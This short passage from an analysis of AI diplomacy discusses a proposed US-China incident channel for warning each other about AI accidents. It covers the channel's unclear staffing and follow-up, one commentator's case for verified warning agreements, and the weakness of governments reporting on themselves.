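The incident channel could still be useful, because if a model caused damage abroad, a quick warning might keep the other government from mistaking an accident for an attack. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Daley considers an agreement to warn each other weaker than a cap on AI but easier to reach, and the version he describes has monitors who can check what each side reports.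 The present channel instead relies on each government to report its own accidents, which a government with a secret project would have good reason to hide.
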